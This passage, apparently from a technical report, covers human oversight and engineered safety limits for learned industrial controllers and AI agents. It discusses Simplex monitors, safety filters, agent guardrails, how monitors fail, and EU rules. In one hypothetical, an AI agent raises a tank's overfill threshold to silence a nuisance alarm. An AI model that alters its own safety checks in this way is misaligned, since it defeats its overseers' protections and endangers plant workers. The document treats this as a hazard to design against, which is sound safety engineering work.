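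Johannes Weyer analysed the collision in 2006. *Control and accountability in highly-automated systems* (Marsden, 2011) summarises a workshop he and the psychologist Gudela Grote organised in 2011 on who should be responsible for such systems. Human-centred automation traditionally tries to keep one operator in command of one system. *Beyond human-centred automation* (Grote, Weyer and Stanton, 2014) shifts the focus to "multi-layered networks". In a network, designers also have to decide how several people's commands fit together and who is responsible for results that none of them controls alone.

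### The "magic human" and the forecast that experience would lose its value

*Man or Machine* (2016), an article from the management consultancy Roland Berger, took almost the opposite view. It forecast that technical expertise, experience and judgement "will hardly add any value at the point of production", because the systems would contain that knowledge and improve it by learning. It expected system architects and configurators to replace skilled workers and middle managers. The architects would write the rules by which production organises itself, and the configurators would adjust production to local conditions.

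The learned controller on the distillation column shows that the forecast was partly right, although the controller's developers still needed veteran operators to check it. But Roland Berger also added a third new job, the continuity engineer, who improvises a solution when one failure threatens to spread through the network. That person would need the practical judgement that the forecast had dismissed, and would have few chances to acquire it.

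Critics use the term "magic human" for an operator whom designers ignore while the system works, but expect to make the right decision at once when it fails, with little information about what went wrong. Cimini and colleagues observe that human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop designs mostly treat operators this way, because both involve people only when there is a problem. Cunha and colleagues described a similar figure, an Operator 4.0 who is never tired and can solve anything.

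The critics propose defining the operator's role at the start of the design, before anyone knows which tasks will be hard to automate. Designers would divide strategic, tactical and operational decisions between people and machines according to what each does well, and vary the level of automation with the situation. Two of the critics, Damien Trentesaux and Patrick Millot, took part in a trial of this approach. *Designing intelligent manufacturing systems through Human-Machine Cooperation principles*, by Pacaux-Lemoine, Trentesaux and colleagues, describes the assistance system they built for people who work with self-organising production, and reports that experiments showed its advantages.

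This is a better answer than the one in the forecast, but operators will still have to improvise, because some failures will surprise everyone no matter what role the designers specified. An operator who makes real decisions every day will at least have recent practice when such a failure occurs.

### Industry 5.0 and its critics

In 2021, the European Commission set up a programme for human-centred factories called Industry 5.0, which aims for human-centricity, sustainability and resilience. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2026), in *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design*, describes it as a reversal of Industry 4.0, because the goal of good work now guides the choice of technology, whereas Industry 4.0 starts with digital technology and then considers what it means for work.

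Both programmes draw on the socio-technical approach, which British researchers developed around 1950. Its advocates design technology, jobs and organisation together because they expect better working conditions to also raise productivity. For the new paint, this would mean a system that explains the suggested temperature and lets operators learn from the result, even though a system that only issued an order might be cheaper.

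Hirsch-Kreinsen, a German sociologist who took part in the debates for years, thinks the approach overestimates how freely companies can choose. According to the research he draws on, good job design pays off, but only in the long run. The costs come early and are hard to estimate, which puts off small firms in particular. The approach also assumes a stable boundary between people and technology, but in smart systems that boundary keeps shifting. For example, an adaptive system might switch twice an hour from needing a person's approval before it acts to acting unless a person vetoes it.

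Workers also differ in what they want. In Hirsch-Kreinsen's own research, low-skilled logistics workers often preferred familiar, predictable routines because they found them less stressful, and some employees have rejected experiments with group work. A factory that gives everyone more decisions to make may therefore be imposing a professional's idea of a good job. That concern is fair, but people may also turn down extra responsibility when it comes without extra pay or time.

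The political support is fading too. Hirsch-Kreinsen reports that investment in Industry 4.0 has stagnated and in part fallen among small and medium-sized German firms, and that works councils see new technology mainly as a way to cut jobs. Unions have turned to saving factories, and one union representative told him that "the hut is burning". His article is an essay based partly on such conversations, so it is better evidence of the mood in Germany than of what happens in factories across Europe. But a veto is of little use if the company can't afford the staff to exercise it, and changing the control architecture can't solve that problem.

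### What factories have tested

Pereira and colleagues looked for a complete human-centred system, one that senses a worker's condition, changes schedules or tasks accordingly, and lets the worker respond to the change. They searched five databases for papers published from 2018 to 2026 and selected 39. None described such a system validated in industry.

Parts of it do exist:

- One platform combines bodily and production data, but managers analyse the results afterwards and nothing changes automatically.
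- Some robots adjust their own behaviour to a person's mental load, without affecting the schedule or anyone's tasks.
- A process controller adjusts the workflow in real time and lets people override it, but it has data only on the machines and workpieces.
- An ergonomics project used recorded video of one worker to find the riskiest tasks and gave them to a robot. This reduced physical strain by 13 percent, but the result was a fixed new workstation that could not respond when somebody got tired.

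Scheduling programs that account for fatigue generally use a standard curve, so they treat two people who have worked for five hours as equally tired, even if one of them slept badly. Pereira and colleagues suggest several reasons why nobody has combined sensors with scheduling programs. Sensor researchers and scheduling researchers work in different fields, scheduling software needs exact numbers but sensors supply rough estimates, and few factories will let researchers experiment on a working line.

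The survey covered only published, peer-reviewed work, so a company may have built such a system without publishing it. The survey also proposes an architecture to fill the gap it found, which gave the researchers some interest in the gap being large. Still, other research is consistent with the finding. *Role of digital technologies to enhance the human integration* (Piardi, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents four experimental case studies, on working with robots, inspection, performance monitoring and health risks, to demonstrate that the technology is feasible. Cimini's architecture had no industrial pilot when it was published.

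Plants have used the simpler arrangements, such as approvals, vetoes and manual overrides, for decades. No one has yet tested in a working factory whether a system can detect when its operator needs help, take over the right decisions, and give them back in time.

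## Technical limits that hold when no operator steps in

In the reactor example, the plant shut itself down before the operator could deal with the rising pressure. Production stopped, but the reactor stayed safe because the shutdown did not depend on a person noticing the problem. Process plants have had this kind of automatic protection for decades, and engineers now want something similar for controllers that learn or adapt. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that testing and verifying such a system beforehand cannot guarantee that it will behave only as its designers anticipated.

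### Independent safety functions

Unlike a controller, a safety function normally acts only when the process gets close to danger, bringing it to a safe state, usually by stopping it. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, divides the equipment into a sensor that detects the danger, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and a final element that acts, such as a valve or circuit breaker. On the paint oven, these could be an extra thermometer, a relay, and a switch that cuts the heating at 230 degrees.

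The oven's controller should share no parts with the safety function. If the controller's thermometer comes loose and reads 50 degrees too low, the controller will heat the air to 250 degrees while the display shows 200. A safety function that used the same thermometer would also read 200. One with its own thermometer would cut the power at 230, whether the controller is a two-term formula or a neural network.

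The parts should also end up in a safe state when they fail. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends final elements, such as spring-closed valves, that move to the safe position when they lose power or signal.

Large plants have several safety systems. One closes the valves around a single unit, another can cut the power to the whole site, and a third responds to fire and gas. Lundteigen explains that they need separate logic units, because the failure of a shared one could disable them all. Two systems sometimes share a shutdown valve to save equipment, but each uses its own electrical device to operate it.

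Independent equipment also has to work. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards, describes how a tank at a fuel depot near London was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. At 3:05 a.m. its level gauge stuck. The control room staff relied on alarms to know when to act, but all three of the gauge's alarms depended on the stuck reading, so none sounded.

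The tank also had an independent switch that should have closed the valves. The installers had not fitted the padlock needed to hold the switch's test lever in the working position, apparently because they thought it only prevented tampering. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after six, injuring over 40 people.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

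After the accident, a task group of regulators and companies insisted that sites work out how reliable their protection has to be before installing it. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examines the method the group suggested. In this method, analysts estimate how often something will start to go wrong and how likely each layer of protection is to fail.

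Suppose a tank's level control fails once every ten years in a way that would overfill the tank, and the company will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The protection may then fail on at most this share of occasions:

(1 / 5,000) ÷ (1 / 10) = 0.002

Engineers sort such figures into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the levels are:

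| Level | Probability that the function fails when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The tank needs a SIL 2 function. An alarm that prompts an operator could provide a small part of the protection. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, or at best one time in a hundred where the company has taken exceptional care. At one in ten, the automatic function could have a failure probability of 0.02, which is SIL 1. The alarm counts only if it doesn't depend on the part that has failed, so the three alarms at Buncefield would not have counted. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance from 2009, rules out SIL 2 or higher for any function that includes an operator's response.

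Since a safety function spends most of its life doing nothing, nobody may notice that it has broken. Its reliability therefore depends on regular tests. For a single device, a common approximation is:

average probability of failure = time between tests / (2 × average time to an unnoticed failure)

If a switch fails unnoticed once in 100 years on average, its average probability of failing when needed is 0.005 if the company tests it every year and 0.025 if the company tests it every five years. The longer interval lowers the switch from safety integrity level (SIL) 2 to SIL 1. If the tester leaves the switch disabled afterwards, the probability is 1.

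A learned controller affects this calculation even though it has no part in the safety function. HSE does not let companies assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A learned controller with little operating history could fail more often. If it started to overfill the tank once a year instead of once in ten years, the same SIL 2 function would permit an overflow every 500 years. A higher SIL could compensate, but Lundteigen warns that higher levels often bring more complicated equipment and that a SIL 4 system may stop production more often.

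### The Simplex architecture

When a controller behaves oddly, the Simplex architecture replaces it and, where possible, keeps the process running, because stopping the plant is expensive. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to make ordinary software upgrades safe. They describe a research department that found better settings for a process and proved them in a pilot plant. The factory never adopted the settings because the technician who wrote the control program had left and the last attempt to change it had halted the process.

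A Simplex system has a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe, and a fallback controller, which is simple and well tested. A monitor decides between them using a switching rule. In the version by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, one cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The complex controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
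2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the process.
3. It checks whether the fallback controller could still recover from there without breaking a limit.
4. If it could, the machine carries out the command. If not, the fallback controller takes over.
5. Once the fallback controller has brought the process well inside the safe range, the monitor hands control back.

The last step uses a stricter limit than the takeover does, so that control does not flip back and forth at the boundary.

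This works even if nobody understands the complex controller, because the safety argument rests on the fallback controller, the monitor and the physics of the process. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Sha and colleagues demonstrated it with an upright pendulum that a computer has to keep balanced. They invited the audience to put any bugs into the control software, and reported that these could not make the balancing worse.

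The switching rule is the hardest part to design. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to create a new one for each use. The operator also has to keep track of which controller is in charge, because the same oven can respond in two different ways. A display that doesn't show this makes mode confusion more likely.

### When the monitor has to act

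Suppose a learned controller sets the inlet valve of a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres. The level must never exceed 3.0 metres, and the valve can admit at most 0.01 cubic metres a second. The fallback controller simply closes the valve. Measuring the level, deciding and closing the valve take up to 20 seconds altogether, so in the worst case the level goes on rising by

0.01 × 20 / 2 = 0.1 metres

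The monitor therefore has to act at 2.9 metres. That threshold is safe however badly the learned controller behaves, provided the numbers are right. If the gauge can read 3 centimetres too low, the threshold has to drop to 2.87 metres. If somebody fits a larger pump that delivers 0.015 cubic metres a second, the level can rise by 15 centimetres and the old threshold is no longer safe.

The British fuel storage guidance includes the same calculation for a tank 20 metres high that fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. An automatic trip takes two minutes to stop the flow, and in that time another 40 cubic metres enter the tank and raise the level by 8 centimetres. The trip is therefore set at 19.92 metres, or slightly lower to allow for surges and for fuel that expands as it warms. The operator needs five minutes to respond to an alarm, so the alarm is set another 20 centimetres lower. In another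 of the guidance's examples, a tank has no automatic trip, and the company allows its staff ten minutes to respond, based on timed exercises. That response time requires 40 centimetres of empty space, so relying on staff reduces the tank's usable capacity as well as being less reliable.

A less cautious monitor for the small tank could rely on the present inflow, but it would have to check each new command before it reaches the valve. At an inflow of 0.002 cubic metres a second, the level rises only 2 centimetres in 20 seconds, so the monitor could wait until 2.98 metres if the inflow stayed the same. But the learned controller might open the valve fully at 2.97 metres. The level would then rise 10 centimetres in 20 seconds, with only 3 centimetres of room left.

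### Safe sets and barrier conditions

With the valve fully open, a level of 2.97 metres is still within the limit, but it is too late to prevent an overflow. A process is safe only if it can stay within its limits from now on. Engineers call the states from which it can do so a safe set. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, use the term "forward invariant" for a set that the process never leaves once it is inside.

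A barrier function, b, measures how far the process is from the edge of the set. It is positive inside and zero at the edge. For the tank, b could be 2.9 minus the level in metres. Every command then has to meet this condition:

b(next) − b(now) ≥ −α × b(now)

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is the largest share of the remaining distance that the process may use up in one step. With α at 0.2, a check every 10 seconds and nothing flowing out, the limits are:

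| Level | Distance to 2.9 m | Largest rise in 10 seconds | Largest inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 m | 0.50 m | 0.10 m | 0.010 m³/s (all the valve can admit) |
| 2.70 m | 0.20 m | 0.04 m | 0.008 m³/s |
| 2.85 m | 0.05 m | 0.01 m | 0.002 m³/s |
| 2.90 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 10 centimetres above 2.9 metres still cover the 20-second delay. A program that applies the condition is a safety filter. It solves a small problem before each command:

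minimise (command − proposed command)², subject to the barrier condition

At 2.70 metres, the filter reduces a proposed inflow of 0.010 to 0.008 but leaves a proposed 0.005 unchanged. The learned controller remains in control, whereas Simplex would have replaced it. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows how a single parameter, α, determines when and how strongly the filter intervenes. With α near 0, it intervenes early and gently, and with α at 1, it intervenes only when the next step would leave the set.

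The tank has only one quantity to watch, but a suitable barrier function is hard to find for a process with many interacting quantities. Schoellig and colleagues describe two other approaches. Reachability analysis calculates the largest safe set on a grid, but the number of grid points multiplies with every quantity added, just as the number of test cases does for a learned controller. A predictive safety filter searches at every step for a backup plan that would bring the process to a small region already known to be safe, which avoids computing the whole set. This moves the work from the design stage to operation, when the computer has to finish it on time.

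An easier option is to penalise violations during training and hope that the controller learns to avoid them. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains why this is rarely enough. Most such methods keep violations low only on average and only once training is over, so a tank could still overflow occasionally. Process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, during training as well as in use.

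### Limits on adaptation and tests on a digital twin

Designers can also restrict the changes a system makes to itself. A cap of 0.4 would have limited the damage when a loose thermometer led the self-tuning heater to double its gain to 0.5, and reaching the cap could have set off an alarm. But the cap would also hold back a heater with worn elements, which would then correct 40 percent of each error instead of half. Designers can also limit how quickly a setting changes, or freeze it when two sensors disagree.

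A digital twin can test a change before it is applied to the plant. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) uses this approach for machines that move a continuous sheet of material from one roll to another. Language-model agents propose changes to the controller, and each change must pass a simulation in which the machine stays within all its operating limits, motor torque does not change too abruptly, and control does not get worse. The system also prepares a rollback to the old settings in advance.

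Testing proposed changes on a digital twin is a better check than asking a tired operator to approve 60 of them a shift, because a simulation can run through many situations in seconds and isn't affected by fatigue. But if the twin of a paint oven has a sound door seal and the real seal leaks, a change that passes the simulation can still fail in the real oven.

### Updating a controller while the plant runs

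Sha and colleagues replace a controller in stages:

1. The new program starts alongside the old one.
2. It receives the live sensor readings and calculates commands, which the system records but does not use.
3. The system waits until the new program's commands have settled.
4. The old program's output goes off and the new one's comes on.

Yokogawa and JSR included a trial like the second stage before they connected the learned controller to the distillation column.

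The new program needs time to settle before it takes over, unless the old one passes on its running total of past errors. The paint oven's proportional-integral controller uses that total to supply the steady 20 percent of power that keeps the oven at 200 degrees. If a replacement started with a total of zero when the oven was at exactly 200 degrees, it would supply no heat and the oven would cool.

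A company may also have to change several programs together, for example when a new oven program requires a slower conveyor. Sha and colleagues' method lets all the new programs settle, then switches to them at the same moment. If any switch fails, all the old programs return, but this does not repair any parts spoiled in the meantime.

Critical systems often run the same program on three computers and follow the majority, which makes the program hard to update safely. If a company updates one computer, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If it updates two and the new version has a bug, the system follows the faulty version. Sha and colleagues instead have the computers judge the one in control by how the plant behaves, and replace it if the plant breaks the agreed limits.

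HSE expects companies to prevent unauthorised changes and to verify after each authorised change that the safety function still works. This is manageable for a learned controller that stays fixed between releases. A controller that keeps learning in production makes constant small updates, and nobody can approve each one. The company then has to freeze and test it periodically, or rely on a monitor that works however the controller changes.

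### Keeping faults local

In the Simplex design of 1995, each part of the plant has its own software module with its own area of memory. The programs in a module communicate with the rest of the plant only through a safety unit, which can lock them out. The safety unit can also run at a higher priority than these programs, so that one stuck in an infinite loop can't keep it from running.

Separate software doesn't remove physical connections. The two ovens that swung between 80 and 120 kilowatts would have done so even if they had run on separate computers. Giving each a fixed share of 50 kilowatts ends the swing, because neither responds to the other any more. But an oven that needs 60 kilowatts for a cold batch then gets only 50, even if the other is switched off. Fixed shares therefore give up the flexibility that Industry 4.0 is supposed to provide. Letting the ovens adjust their shares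 once an hour might be a tolerable compromise.

Identical modules can also fail together. *GURU* (2026), a design for AI agents in critical engineering work, cites experience from nuclear plants, where software faults shared by every copy are the main concern about several systems failing from one cause. The established defence is to build the copies differently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or sensors for learned components. If 20 production cells all run the same learned controller, a situation it handles badly could stop all 20 at once, when the operator can fix only seven or eight an hour.

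### Trials on learned controllers and AI agents

The most informative recent figures come from a delivery robot. Jäger and colleagues required it to stay within one metre of its path and deliberately introduced faults into its main controller. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety proof, a monitor that looked one step ahead, or 0.05 seconds, kept the robot within the limit every time. On the real robot, the same monitor failed badly. Added together, their results from circular tracks with different bends and fallback controllers were:

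| How far ahead the monitor looked | Takeovers by a fallback controller | Safety violations | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and sensor noise. A more realistic simulation that included both had suggested that half a second would be enough. On the real robot it nearly was, and all three violations occurred with a design that switched between two fallback controllers. This result shows people who plan to approve changes on a digital twin how much a good simulation can miss. The monitor used only 0.028 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle on average, and 4.13 at worst. It also protected a main controller that had learned by imitation.

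Safety filters have also had encouraging results. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) tested one on learned controllers for a 7-joint robot arm and a 19-joint humanoid. The filter substantially reduced violations of the robots' limits without measurably harming normal performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations in a simulated benchmark where a vehicle could always make itself safe by stopping. Its filter checked whether the vehicle could still reach a safe state.

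For language-model agents, the limits have to cover actions as well as physical quantities. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into checks that a program applies before an agent acts. For example, a check blocks a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the main ingredient of bleach. In GURU, which applies the Simplex idea, learned agents are the complex part, validated calculation programs are the fallback, and a rules engine selects between them.

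*ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. The check added less than 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 for automated driving. Either delay is negligible for an agent that proposes a set-point every eight minutes, but 100 milliseconds is the whole cycle of a controller that acts ten times a second. Because the result is an estimate, it can't replace a proven limit.

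These results come from robots, simulations and household or driving tasks. The field test on the distillation column took place in a real chemical plant, but because it went well, it provides little evidence of how well the plant's interlocks would contain a bad policy. Testing that would require deliberately introducing faults, as Jäger and colleagues did, and few plant managers would agree to that on a live column.

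### Where technical limits fail

A monitor protects only against the hazards its designers specified. The tank's monitor measures only the liquid's level, so it would not respond if the learned controller let the liquid overheat. HSE gives the example of a control system for mixing batches of chemicals, in which the wrong quantities could start an unintended reaction. Even a known hazard can be worse than expected. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the Buncefield explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have anticipated from what was known at the time.

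Monitors can also fail when they rely on shared or indirect measurements. In HSE's example, a reactor's stirrer spreads heat so that the cooling works. If the blades fall off, a sensor on the shaft will still show the normal speed, but a measurement of the turning force will reveal the loss. For storage tanks, the British guidance suggests an alarm that sounds when the ordinary gauge and the safety sensor give different readings. Such an alarm might have exposed the stuck gauge at Buncefield, but only if the safety sensor had measured the level continuously instead of acting as a switch.

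Some processes have no safe stop, so closing a valve or cutting the power is the wrong response. Lundteigen lists chemical reactions that may run away unless they are completed, nuclear reactors that need cooling after a fault, and aircraft that must keep flying to an airport. The fallback in such cases has to be a working controller with its own reliable power and cooling, which is harder to keep simple. In rail signalling and much machinery, control and safety can't be separated, so engineers have to build the whole control system to the safety standard, which leaves little room for a learned controller.

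Needless switching is a more common problem. A monitor that checks once a second and is wrong once in 100,000 checks will interrupt the process about six times a week. During the robot trial, a sudden jump in the planned path set off one such takeover. Using three sensors and acting only when two agree greatly reduces false alarms. If each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 percent of checks, and their faults are unrelated, at least two will give one in the same check about 0.03 percent of the time. Safety filters can also switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, wearing out valves and motors. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that they can also trap a system in an unwanted resting point or an endless cycle. For instance, a robot may stop for good in front of a pillar because the filter blocks every step towards the goal behind it.

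People who put up with false alarms may switch the protection off. Under the British guidance, companies may override a safety sensor only where they can justify it, and should not override the final element at all. Under the same guidance, each shift should tell the next which trips are out of action.

Deliberate tampering is harder to manage, because a network connection that lets a supplier update a controller may also give access to the monitor. HSE warns that remote diagnostic systems can affect safety functions by changing software or settings. In 2017, the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and was discovered after the plant shut down. An AI agent with access to the plant's settings could do similar damage by accident, for example by raising the tank's threshold from 2.9 to 3.1 metres to stop a nuisance alarm. The adaptive system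 should therefore be unable to change its own monitor. HSE prefers simple technology for protection where it is adequate, and a float switch wired straight to the valve has no settings that can be changed over a network.

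## What law and standards require of human oversight

European law requires manufacturers to build protections into dangerous machines that work whether or not anyone is watching, such as a float switch on a tank. For some AI systems, it also requires them to make human oversight possible. Most of these duties are in the EU's AI Act of 2024 and its Machinery Regulation of 2023. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of them and changed the AI Act so that most of it no longer applies to AI in machinery.

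### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest technical duties for high-risk systems. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In a factory, the deployer is normally the employer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online text that includes the July 2026 changes, has five paragraphs on human oversight.

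Under paragraph 1, providers must design a high-risk system, including its displays, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. This applies in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness, so oversight cannot replace sound design.

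Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. For example, an oven maker could fit a display of how much power the heater has left, or write in the manual that a trained person must check it every shift, which is cheaper but leaves the work to the operator.

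Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. In the paint shop it might look like this:

| Point | Ability | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Notice that a heater needs more power every week | The controller keeps the temperature steady |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | Remember that a proposed set-point may be wrong | The proposals have been right for months |
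| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that "200 degrees" comes from the tag on the drum | The approval screen uses the same tag |
| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Restore the old set-point | Yellowed paint stays yellow |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switch off the oven | Some processes have no safe stop |

Paragraph 5 requires two people to confirm identifications by certain biometric systems, so it hardly concerns production.

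Article 14 does not require a person to approve a decision before the system acts, so a design that gives the operator only a veto can comply. The article also sets no time within which an operator must be able to respond, which would have been useful for the reactor that trips after four minutes.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers that deploy high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Before using the system at the workplace, they must inform workers and their representatives.

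"Support" may be the most important item in that list, because an operator responsible for 14 cells can be competent, trained and fully authorised and still have no time to oversee anything. But Article 26 sets no staffing ratio and leaves employers free to organise their own resources. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

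### When a factory system counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, covered by one of the EU product laws that the Act lists, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified what a safety component is. AI that only assists users, optimises performance, automates work or checks quality does not count as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

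A learned controller that runs the paint oven is probably not a safety component if the separate cut-off at 230 degrees guards against its failures. A camera that has learned to recognise people and stops a robot when someone comes near plainly is one. This distinction sensibly concentrates on danger, but it also means that many of the systems operators find hardest to follow, such as schedulers, energy managers and learned controllers protected by a good interlock, may never come under Article 14.

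The Act separately lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and software that evaluates workers or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Adaptive automation that takes decisions away from an operator because a wristband detects fatigue could well fall into the second category. Automation that responds only to the number of cells waiting for help probably would not, which gives companies a legal reason to use workload rather than data from the worker's body.

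The European Union moved the whole Machinery Regulation to a list of product laws, and high-risk AI covered by those laws is exempt from most of the AI Act. Articles 14 and 26 therefore no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, interprets the change the same way in its analysis *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those of Article 14.

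The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26 of the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. This is logical, because the Machinery Regulation mainly governs manufacturers, but it has no equivalent of the employer's duty to give overseers authority and support. Older EU directives on workplace safety still require employers to provide safe equipment and train people to use it, but they do not mention AI.

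The main dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect, and later units of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. Process plants keep equipment for decades, so some operators could work with exempt systems for most of their careers.

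### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and sets special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a term it does not define. Intertek (2025), a testing company, wrote that the term had caused considerable debate and covers much more than many technologists would assume. It is unclear, for example, whether the term covers a controller that learned in a simulator and has not changed since, like the one on Yokogawa's distillation column.

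The strictest procedure applies when machine learning performs a safety function. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess six categories of product, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour. The robot's camera would need this assessment if it kept learning.

Manufacturers of self-evolving machines that work with varying degrees of autonomy also have to meet these requirements:

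- The risk assessment covers hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.
- The machine cannot act outside its defined task and space.
- It records data on safety-related decisions by its software and keeps them for a year.
- People can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Where relevant, the machine tells operators in an understandable way "what it is going to do and why".

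For machinery in general, neither the machine nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This would bar an agent from raising a tank's safety threshold to silence a nuisance alarm.

The duty to explain planned actions goes beyond Article 14, which requires only that people can interpret the output. The paint shop's planning program could generate such explanations from its knowledge store. A learned policy can show its next actions, but often not the reasons for them. If a requirement can't be met with the current state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close as possible, so a forecast of valve movements might be acceptable for now.

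Some of the most useful provisions apply to every machine and do not mention AI. Designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", limit the need for operators to intervene, and avoid overloading them with information. Operators must be able to check that warning devices work at any time. If a machine has several control positions, using one must disable the others, except for stop controls. An emergency stop may back up other protective measures but not replace them.

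These provisions fit the evidence on attention better than Article 14 does. They will soon be in the same annex as Article 14's requirements, and manufacturers will have to reconcile the two. A machine that requires someone to watch a screen for hours arguably breaks the ergonomic rule, however well the screen is designed. A design in which alarms flag unusual cases for a person to judge could satisfy both, although operators who intervene less also get less practice.

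The Regulation treats machines that work together under common control as a single machine, and a company that builds a machine for its own use counts as its manufacturer. A paint shop that connects an oven, a conveyor and a robot to function as one may therefore become a manufacturer without intending to, and have to assess the risks of the combined machine. That assessment has to include the interactions between the machines, so it should cover a fault like the one that made two ovens swing between 80 and 120 kilowatts.

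### Standards for safety functions and robots

Laws set out what a machine has to achieve, and technical standards supply most of the detail. Companies generally don't have to follow the standards, but a manufacturer that meets a standard officially recognised by the EU can presume that it complies with the legal requirements it covers.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. They define the safety integrity levels used for a tank's overfill protection. Both require everyone who works on a safety function, from the first hazard study to its removal, to be competent for the task. IEC 61511 also requires engineers to design the system around human abilities and limits, and companies to train operators in what the system protects against, how to shut the plant down by hand, and when they may bypass a trip.

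The standards leave little room for learning inside the safety function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults, and against software that rearranges itself while running, at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. An ordinary controller can still learn if a separate safety function guards it. In the foreword to the *German Standardization Roadmap Industrie 4.0* (2023), published by the standards organisations DIN and DKE, Dieter Wegener conceded that functional safety had insufficient answers, or none, to questions about AI in dynamic decisions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that followed in 2024, describes ways to combine AI with safety functions but sets no binding requirements.

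The robot standard ISO 10218, revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011, mostly deals with how to protect people from robots. The revision incorporates an earlier specification for robots that share a space with workers and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper is dangerous with a blade.

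One permitted method keeps a minimum distance between person and robot. Suppose someone walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The sensors and controller need 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. With 0.1 metres for measurement error, the robot has to react at a distance of at least

1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.99 metres

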